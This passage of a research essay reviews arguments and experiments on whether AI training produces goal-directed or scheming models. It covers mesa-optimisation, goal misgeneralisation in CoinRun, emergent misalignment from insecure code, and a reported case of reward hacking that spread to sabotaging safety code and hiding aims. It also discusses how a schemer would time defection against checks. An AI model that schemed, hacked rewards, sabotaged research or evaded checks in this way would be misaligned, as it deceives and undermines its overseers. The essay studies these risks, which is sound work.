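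They also disagreed about whether training could find such a cautious network. Kosoy reasoned that a malign model contains information about when its own prediction is false, so a search strong enough to find that model should also be able to find one that uses this information to ask for help. Hubinger thought the cautious model would be harder to find because its goal is more complex, citing his toy comparison of two planners. Kosoy didn't think her reward was complex. It can be written as a one-line formula, which supports her view, although the network would also have to represent what the formula refers to.

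Cohen also objected that human scientists consider many hypotheses and design experiments to choose between them, so a system that settles for the easiest model to find, as in Hubinger's picture of local search, couldn't do science at a human level. Hubinger replied that SGD can't do science itself but could probably find a network that does. If he is right, the trained network weighs the hypotheses. But Cohen's theorem applies to a learner that follows a fixed rule for when to ask, and an untrustworthy network could weigh hypotheses well without following that rule.

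### Checking actions against a cautious theory

Later work by Cohen and others applies similar ideas to checking the actions of an AI system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking an action if its estimated risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to a committee on which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Following the most pessimistic member would always be safe, but some members' theories are much less plausible than others. Their method therefore picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. For example:

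| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 0.045 |
| 3 | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 5.5%. The method picks theory 2 and reports 50%. This is a safe overestimate if theory 1 is true, but too low if theory 3 is. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations, the reported risk will be at least as high as the true one. The proof works because the true theory eventually dominates the posterior. They don't establish how many observations are enough, but note that further assumptions would allow such estimates.

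Like the imitation result, this one requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. It also requires every theory on the list to predict a different distribution of observations. Two theories that predict the same data but disagree about harm would violate this condition, and more data of the same kind would never separate them. If the true theory isn't on the list, the posterior settles on the theories that come closest to predicting the data, and these could still be wrong about harm.

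Bengio and colleagues assume that machine learning can approximate the posterior closely enough. They mention that the simplest approximation puts all its weight on the most probable theory. In the example, that would leave only theory 1, so the method would report a risk of 0.1% even if theory 2 were true.

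## Whether selection for performance yields goal-directed models

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee protects against hypotheses that plan to do harm. But a network might fit its training data very well without planning for anything, and then it would have no unintended goal to guard against. To forecast how often training produces a model with an unintended goal, one needs two probabilities:

P(goal-directed and unintended) = P(goal-directed) × P(unintended | goal-directed)

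Carlsmith's 25% probability of scheming assumes that the model is coherently goal-directed. Someone who accepts his number and thinks a model has a 50% chance of being goal-directed should put the overall chance of scheming at 12.5%, or at 0.5% if they think the chance of goal-directedness is only 2%.

Arguments about the number of possible goals bear on the second probability. Suppose there are 1,000 unintended goals for every acceptable one, all equally likely. A goal-directed model then has an unintended goal about 99.9% of the time, whether 90% of capable models are goal-directed or only 1%. Hubinger's comparison of two planners shows why. The length of the planning machinery cancels out because both planners contain it, but it wouldn't cancel in a comparison with a model that relies on rules of thumb. If we extended the count to such models, a larger number of goals would add to the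 planners' total weight. But the result would also depend on the lengths of the planning machinery and the rules of thumb, and the arguments about goals don't estimate either.

Carlsmith warns against confusing doubts about goal-directedness in general with doubts about schemers in particular, though he admits that the two can be hard to separate. AlphaStar, a system trained to play the video game StarCraft, adapts its play flexibly enough to win that one could call it goal-directed, but it is brittle in other ways. To scheme, it would have to be far more goal-directed than the game requires. So a generous definition of "goal-directed" raises the probability that a model counts as goal-directed, but lowers the probability that a model which meets the definition is a schemer.

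Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so. They distinguish a mesa-optimiser's internal objective from its behavioural objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Even a brick has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to do whatever it does. They assume that a model which searches internally will also behave as if it had a coherent goal. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such behaviour. Evidence that networks learn to search is therefore evidence of goal-directedness only to the extent that this assumption holds.

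### Why training might favour search

The main argument for expecting mesa-optimisers is that a search procedure can take less space to store than the behaviour it produces. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that has to output a path through one complicated maze. It could store every turn, or store a path-finding procedure and run it on the maze. If the maze has 1,000 junctions with two choices at each, the list of turns takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the procedure takes 300. A preference for short programs would then favour the procedure by 700 bits, and the network could solve other mazes too, although it had trained on only one.

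Defenders of this argument often say that a compact procedure leaves more parameters free to vary, just as a short program leaves more bits free on the 20-bit computer. They therefore expect SGD to find compact procedures more often.

Varied tasks may also favour search. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a model that does x bits of search whenever it runs, and divide the rest among the tasks as ready-made rules. Each task then gets

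(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Take P = 1,000, and suppose that each bit of search costs ten bits to build. The two extremes give:

| Number of tasks | Bits per task, rules only | Bits per task, search only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

Search does better once there are more than ten tasks, because the trained model can apply all of its search to whichever task comes up. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. Real tasks overlap, for instance, so a rule learned for one often helps with another, and the trained model's running time limits how much it can search.

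The details of training can also work against search. A penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance, and Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. SGD also has to reach the search procedure in small steps. If most of the procedure must be in place before it improves the score, SGD faces the same difficulty as with the product of three variables. Memory, by contrast, favours search, because a model that can store intermediate results has more time to complete one. Models that write out their reasoning have this kind of memory.

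A more direct argument relies on performance rather than simplicity. In the discussion of their essay, a defender of counting arguments asked Belrose and Pope whether they thought AI systems would fail to learn goal-directed reasoning even if people trained them on tasks that call for it and scored the outcomes. If the reward for an action depends on what happens over the next month, a model that ignores those consequences will score worse than one that takes them into account. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train models this way, because people want help with long projects such as making a company profitable.

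I find selection for performance the most convincing reason to expect goal-directed models, but it supports only goals that extend about as far into the future as the training tasks. Carlsmith points out that no training run can directly punish a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion. He still thinks longer tasks make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, since the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences. The limit also weakens when people reward short-term behaviour for the long-term results they expect from it, because the model may then come to pursue results that arrive long after the reward.

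### A general problem-solver without a fixed goal

The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the compression argument fails because SGD isn't biased towards short programs. A path-finding program is short partly because it can repeat the same few lines in a loop. In a single pass through a standard network, each layer runs once, so a search with many rounds may need separate parameters for each round. The 700-bit advantage in the maze example could therefore shrink or disappear.

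Critics also point out that constantly searching for the best way to achieve one fixed objective would be a poor use of limited computation. People rarely work like that, and instead reuse old solutions, break problems into parts and look for analogies. One defender of the compression argument accepted this and dropped the word "search". He expects a compact, general problem-solver that can take almost any goal and work out how to achieve it, probably with many stored shortcuts.

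In that form, the argument gives less support for a single, lasting goal. A commenter replied that goals can be compressed in the same way as plans. A model could store a short procedure that produces a suitable objective from its surroundings, instead of a single objective for all situations. A model that tries to win at chess and to be clear in emails might have an overarching goal that explains both, or it might just have learned what to aim for in each setting, and compression favours the general problem-solver in both cases.

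Belrose and Pope doubt that training would keep the problem-solver separate from its goals. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a system able to pursue any goal equally well would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal and couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. In Carlsmith's example, a bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat someone who reasons explicitly about every trade, but those instincts would fail in the cryptocurrency market.

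Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a system has a separate goal and a general engine for pursuing it, with "messy" goal-directedness, which emerges from a mix of habits, impulses and local rules. He places humans in the middle, because they can work out how to do an unfamiliar job but also do things out of habit, like eating biscuits they never decided to take. He expects AI systems of similar ability to need some general reasoning of the kind humans use for unfamiliar jobs. A messy system can still be dangerous, since people with messy motives still seek power. Messiness makes Hubinger's equations less realistic, though, because the network may have no separate part that corresponds to U.

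### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the belief that a separate inner goal explains behaviour. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that talk of a goal summarises patterns in behaviour. On this view, a model learns many rules that apply in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to describe the result as pursuing a goal. Belrose and Pope rely on goal reductionism when they answer Huemer's rule by arguing that goals aren't more basic than behaviour.

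They support this by arguing that a goal can't change unless behaviour changes in at least one possible situation. If two models would act identically in every situation, a difference between their goals would have no practical consequences. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out scheming. A reductionist can still define schemers by their behaviour and ask how likely training is to produce that behaviour, but can't take the shortcut of drawing a goal at random from a list.

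One critic replied that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. For example, someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and know the ticket will get them there. Reductionists can accept this as a useful explanation while denying that the goal is stored in a separate component. The remaining disagreement is about whether advanced models will do enough of this kind of reasoning for it to control their behaviour.

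Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. They imagine a hospital's planning system that asks a language model for a set of plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past plans, and on whether they led to malpractice lawsuits, estimates the chance that each new plan will lead to one, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system counts as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but its plans depend heavily on what the language model tends to propose. If one in a trillion of the model's proposals is a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, the chance that such a plan appears among 1,000 proposals is about one in a billion.

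If N were enormous, the candidates would include rare plans. Belrose and Pope expect the system to choose plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as a plan to tell the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to choose hacking or blackmail, because plans about cleaning and checking would look more like the safe plans in the training data.

The example shows that an internal search for a simple objective needn't lead to scheming, but the example relies on a classifier that scores plans by their resemblance to past ones. A system that accurately predicted the consequences of each plan might score blackmail highly, because a hospital that cancels all its operations can't be sued for botching them. Whether the example applies to advanced models therefore depends on how they evaluate plans. Training on real outcomes seems likely to reward accurate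 predictions of consequences, so the example is less reassuring for models trained that way.

### Fodor's frog

According to Belrose and Pope, goal realism led the philosopher Jerry Fodor to reject the theory of natural selection. In a frog's environment, small black dots are usually flies. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots therefore catch the same meals, so selection can't favour either one. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which one a frog is aiming at, and that natural selection couldn't account for it.

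Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who answered that frogs have no inner goal that precise. They argue that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than giving them a precise goal, and that SGD has the same task. In their view, a system that behaves well in those situations is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

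But the frog is much like the agent trained in mazes with red doors. One can deny that the frog has a precise goal and still ask whether it would snap at a black dot that isn't a fly. We can't tell from its past meals, which fit both possibilities. So goal reductionism replaces the question about inner goals with one about behaviour in new situations, and that behaviour could still be bad. A critic of the essay mentioned the sharp fall in birth rates in South Korea and China, where people do encounter the modern world even though evolution didn't select them in it.

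Belrose and Pope think their view makes that question easier to study. If training teaches a model to imitate its data, and the data show people pursuing certain goals, we can expect the model to act as if it had similar goals. They acknowledge that the data may contain conflicting patterns and nobody knows which will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

There may be no objective way to tell how goal-directed a model is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines attempts to find goals in a network's behaviour and in its internal states, and concludes that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, the probability that a model is goal-directed has no definite value until someone chooses a standard. We could still assign a probability to a specific action, such as disabling a monitoring system when nobody is watching.

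### Assuming a capable planner

In his comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes argues that some of these doubts are irrelevant to concerns about powerful AI. He agrees that most networks can't plan or deceive. Networks with random parameters certainly can't, and GPT-2, an early language model, couldn't do so effectively. But people who worry about powerful AI are asking what it would do if someone built it. They already assume that training has produced a network that can plan, so it doesn't matter how unlikely that was beforehand.

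Suppose that only one network in a billion can plan well, but that every network capable enough to be dangerous is one of them. A dangerous network can then plan well, however rare that ability is among random networks. So Belrose and Pope's point that shallow networks are bad at long chains of reasoning may be a reason to expect powerful AI to arrive later, but not to expect it to be safer when it does.

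This reply works for the ability to plan, but goal-directedness requires more than that. A model might plan very well when a user gives it a task and still have no aim of its own that lasts from one conversation to the next. Likewise, even if a model can deceive people, it may not have a goal that gives it a reason to.

### The extra work of scheming

Schemers have to do more than other capable planners. Carlsmith estimates that deciding to pretend takes 0.1% of a model's computation, but that excludes the computation needed to check whether the time has come to defect and, for some schemers, to secretly undermine their developers in the meantime.

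He compares the checking to choosing the moment for a coup in a police state, where the police control much of what one sees and keep staging fake opportunities. A schemer that puts too much effort into checking will do worse at its tasks, and training will select against this. If it waits too long, it may help people build better defences. Secret sabotage takes even more effort, because the schemer has to act against its developers and keep its cover story consistent, much as a murderer has to invent and keep track of a story about the night of the murder when an innocent suspect can just remember it.

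How much this matters depends on how much more capable the schemer is than the people checking it. An adult, for example, can easily fool children at a bluffing game. Developers can also make deception harder by giving models less time, making them plan in writing that people can read, and setting more convincing traps, though these measures may make the models less useful.

If goal-directedness is messy, a schemer may also be worse at the job itself. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other is waiting to be paid so he can make paperclips. The first will probably do better, because he has developed tastes and habits that suit the work. Carlsmith finds this speculative and gives it little weight, since plenty of people do excellent work just for the money.

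The disadvantages of checking and sabotage are good reasons to consider a schemer less likely, especially among models only slightly more capable than humans. They are weaker reasons for much more capable models, which might do the same reasoning with little effort. They don't apply to a model that openly pursues the wrong goal because it doesn't know it is in training.

### Planning inside trained networks

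Researchers have looked for planning by examining what networks compute. One common tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict something, such as a future move, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains that information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

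*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It tests the network without the engine's separate search program, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the network's activity on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of next move. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. The result partly confirms this, because it shows the network looking ahead along one line of play, while a tree search compares many. Leela was also trained using the results of a hand-written search, so the network had a planner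 to imitate.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, gives cleaner evidence because researchers have trained agents to play it by reward alone. A wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve, so planning helps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) reports that an agent sometimes paced in circles before a difficult stretch, which gave it extra steps of computation. Probes could predict the agent's future actions from its internal activity, and changing that activity along the directions the probes had found changed what the agent did next.

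Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read the directions in which a Sokoban agent would later push boxes across each square. The agent built up routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and altering these internal routes made it follow different ones. During training, it became able to form such plans at about the same time as it became able to benefit from extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced part of this process to particular connections in the network, including some that cause it to abandon a route when the route runs into an obstacle.

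Language models plan too, at least over short distances. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

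These studies show that SGD can find some form of planning, which makes it hard to maintain that trained networks only react to their current input. But none of them found a separate, lasting goal like the one Hubinger's U represents. The Sokoban agent sees the target squares in its input, so it can plan from them without a stored objective. The rhyme experiment came closest to finding a separate goal, because when researchers replaced the target word, the model changed the rest of the line to fit. However, the original target came from the poem, and the model needed it for only one line.

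## What trained models show about which goals are learned

A network that can plan may plan towards a goal its trainers never wanted, and its behaviour in training may not reveal this. Researchers can test which goal a model has learned by training it in a world where two goals earn the same reward, then moving it to one where they earn different rewards.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still ran skilfully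 to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its reward specified.

An agent that only runs right will still hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for their paper *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that moved or jumped right at random. They suspect the agent's lead of 3.6 percentage points came from its skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

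"Go right" describes what the agents did, but it doesn't fully describe the goals the network had learned. In this kind of training, the network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin. This fits Belrose and Pope's view of goals as summaries of behaviour better than it fits the idea that a network stores one goal in one place.

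The agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level.

Astronomically many odd rules fit a training set in which one coin in fifty has been moved, yet the agents still learned to pursue the coin. Davis cites their success as evidence against arguments that count such rules, since those arguments would have predicted failure here too. Langosco and colleagues draw a more worrying lesson, that rewarding the right thing isn't enough to make a model pursue it. Their 100,000 levels already varied a great deal, but this didn't help until they also varied the coin's position, the one feature that separated the two goals. That feature is obvious in CoinRun,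 and moving a coin is much easier than creating the kind of opportunity that would expose a schemer.

The two lessons are compatible. If training favours the easiest goal to learn that fits the training data, it should find "go right" when the coin never moves and "get the coin" when it sometimes does. The failure also appeared consistently across random seeds, so these agents weren't learning a goal at random from the many that fit.

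Moving the goal a little doesn't always work so well. In a maze game from the same study, a mouse learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. The experimenters trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they still relied on location to find the cheese until the region was quite large.

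### When a wrong goal scores well enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove when a proxy goal can survive. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can cost the agent reward. Let ε be how far below the best possible average reward a trained agent may fall, with the total reward in each level between 0 and 1. If

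α ≤ ε

then some agent that pursues the proxy everywhere is still good enough. It behaves perfectly on most levels and loses at most 1 on each of the rest, so its average falls by at most α. With coins moved in 2% of levels and a tolerance of 2%, an agent that never looks for the coin could pass.

In CoinRun, though, 2% was enough to change the agents' behaviour a great deal. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a bad agent exists among those that score well enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they are describing what is possible, not modelling inductive bias. Demski's argument also showed only that a search might find a mesa-optimiser.

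One proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's reward and the best reward possible there. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin has moved, so the adversary will keep producing such levels. An agent that does nearly as well as possible against a perfect adversary provably can't misgeneralise within the available levels. In experiments, existing approximations of this method did better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The guarantee also requires that developers can create the situations that reveal a wrong goal and reward the right behaviour in them.

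Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person choose between two hypotheses about the reward, which their program generated from unrewarded images of the new levels. The hypotheses corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. Choosing between them takes one bit of information, and after more training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The method is proprietary and its developers are promoting it, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that a simple game can have very few plausible goals.

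### Goals left over from earlier training

Even a short list of possible goals doesn't tell us which one training will produce. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Someone who assumed colour and shape were equally likely to matter would have predicted an even split.

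Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in their mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. So strong biases towards particular features do exist, but they can differ between experiments.

Their study is unusual in measuring the goals of many separately trained agents. They trained 12 agents to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross, and 96 more to reach one kind and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. To see whether its choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s and assumed that

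P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

An object that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, even though the reward did not require the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently. This shows that the agents' choices followed a ranking, but an agent can have a ranking without planning far ahead.

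Reversing the order of two training stages could also change agents' final preferences considerably. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after a second stage that no longer rewarded those features. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned to care much less about the second goal's new features. These results show path dependence in the goals themselves, which the experiments with repeated seeds and overall accuracy couldn't measure.

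Brown and Young could still predict much of the outcome. They described each agent by a few numbers that stood for what it valued, and simulated how training would change those numbers. The simulation also worked for some kinds of training sequence they hadn't used to fit it. So the goals an agent learns can depend on its training sequence and still be predictable to someone who knows that sequence, at least in 8 × 8 mazes with objects of a few colours and shapes.

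### The pretrained model as a prior

All these agents started from random weights. The developers of a language model first pretrain it to predict a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it to act as an assistant. When fine-tuning starts, the network already contains concepts of honesty, crime and helpfulness, and can write as an honest, criminal or helpful person. The relevant prior for fine-tuning is therefore the pretrained model, and a prior based on random weights could be badly misleading.

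For one common method, the mathematics makes this precise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text y, π(y) for the probability under the fine-tuned model, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

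(average of r(y)) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over texts that the fine-tuned model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, rewrites the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

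This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. For two behaviours, a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose that the pretrained model behaves honestly 99% of the time and cheats the other 1%, and that cheating earns 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of cheating by e⁵, or about 148. The odds go from 99:1 against cheating to about 3:2 in favour. The result is very sensitive to β:

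| β | Factor by which the odds of cheating rise | Final probability of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

If the two behaviours earn equal rewards, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 99:1 for every β. A behaviour that starts extremely rare also needs a large reward to become common. With β = 0.1, one that starts at odds of one in 10¹⁵ would need about 3.5 more reward than the other to reach even odds.

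Without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, however unlikely that text was before. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Hubinger and his critics argued about whether SGD resembles sampling or a search for the single best model. Developers can move between something like the two by changing β, although the candidates here are texts, not whole models.

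That last difference limits what we can learn about goals from the formula. The formula gives the ideal probabilities of responses to prompts like those in training. To predict what the model would do with an unfamiliar opportunity, we also have to assume something about how the network generalises.

Real training may also miss the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. For example, they can't yet explain why the average reward in another group's experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence throughout training.

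### Training on bad code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already had safety training, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a small set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should rule over humans. The original model gave almost none. This spread of misaligned behavior beyond the fine-tuning task is known as emergent misalignment.

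Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others obtained clearer versions later that year by training models on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as risky financial tips. About 99% of their models' answers were coherent, compared with 67% in the earlier work. They also asked why the models didn't learn to give bad advice only on that one topic. They could train a model to do this, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other topics.

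The general solution was more efficient than the other, because it reached a low loss with a smaller change to the weights. It was also more stable, because its loss rose less when the weights were disturbed. It therefore lies close to the starting point and tolerates small changes in the parameters, two features that the volume arguments would lead us to expect in a model that SGD finds easily.

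In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to reach the narrow solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. None produced a model that learned the training data equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, lower loss on the narrow data was associated with greater general misalignment.

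Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. Nobody had asked the models to be malicious in general, yet training found general malice more easily than a narrow bad habit. That supports Hubinger's worry that training can favor a simple unintended property over a more complicated one. But malice is a familiar human trait that the pretrained model could already represent, rather than an arbitrary goal from a long list. If pretraining makes malice easy to select, it may also make decency easy to select.

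### Which character would write this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a similar explanation. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters (personas), because predicting text requires predicting the people who write it and appear in it. Later training refines one character, the Assistant. Training on an example of the Assistant's behaviour raises the probability of characters who would behave that way.

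Made-up numbers can show how this could work. Suppose the pretrained model gives odds of 99:1 that the Assistant is a decent programmer rather than a malicious one. A decent programmer leaves an unannounced security hole in 1% of tasks, and a malicious one does so in 50%. One example with such a hole multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises its probability from 1% to about 34%. A second raises it to about 96%.

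Now suppose the user asks for code with a security hole, perhaps to test a scanner. Both programmers would supply it, so the example leaves the odds at 99:1. Developers use this idea in inoculation prompting, where they change the training prompts to request the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same insecure code with such prompts didn't become broadly misaligned, a difference that would be hard to explain by the code alone.

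Marks and colleagues describe work at OpenAI that found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Increasing the feature made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text.

Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, though. Under the rule, the 6,000 insecure programs in the example above would make malice almost certain, but GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions. A malicious character that behaves well most of the time could also explain those answers, but even Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support treating fine-tuning as pure conditioning.

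Some of the misalignment may come from forgetting. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers caused some. A good chemistry answer seems unlikely to suggest a malicious author, so the further training may have made the models forget some of their earlier safety training.

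Misaligned models' harmlessness scores on individual questions also correlated with the pretrained model's. On sets of 1,414 general questions and 320 questions about harm, the average correlation was 0.30, so one model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the other's. Internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in the scores afterwards. The prior therefore partly predicts where the model will misbehave, but the fine-tuning data also matters.

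### Cheating in training

A training set of insecure code is artificial, but models can also learn bad behaviour from the rewards their developers use. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model might make a test program exit early so that the program reports success.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported what happened when a model learned to do this. They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could exploit. After it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to those tasks. It tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of attempts. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims half of the time.

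Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misalignment, although it still cheated. This agrees with the results on insecure code, since permission to cheat makes cheating weaker evidence of bad character.

The experimenters chose tasks that the model could exploit and told it how to exploit them, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training produces a model that sabotages. But the result weakens the reassuring assumption that a model that learns to cheat on tests learns nothing else.

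### Motives that earn the same reward

A model can cheat for several different motives. Alex Mallen and others proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to predict a trained model's motives from how training selects among them. In their account, cognitive patterns are the parts of a model's computation that drive its actions. The prediction depends on how much the actions each pattern produces in training help that pattern survive and influence behaviour after release.

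A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several kinds of pattern that could do equally well in training. A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or influence after release, for its own sake. A schemer pursues that influence as a means to some long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happen to work in training, such as flattering users and writing code that recognises the tests. In the ideal case, they all behave identically during training and cheat whenever cheating would increase reward.

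When a reward-seeker and a kludge earn equal rewards, selection leaves the odds between them where the prior set them, as in the KL formula. The follow-up post argues that the distinction still matters a great deal after release. A capable reward-seeker might find new ways to seize its reward. A kludge is less likely to pursue a new strategy competently, because its aims fit only the situations it trained in. We can't tell from a high rate of reward hacking which of the two a developer has made.

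Marks and colleagues suggest that some of the missing prior might come from the text a model is trained on. They began an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to hide its interest in making paperclips. Its fine-tuning seems unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI mention them often. A goal drawn evenly from all possible goals would hardly ever involve paperclips, so the training text must affect which goals the model expresses. This doesn't show that the model would act on a goal that researchers had prompted it to mention.

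Personas may not account for all of a trained model's goals. In one test, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and one that it strongly dislikes. The model assigned 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version usually stayed near 50%. The model was writing the user's words, so fine-tuning had affected more than how it writes the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles whether a model has aims outside its personas.

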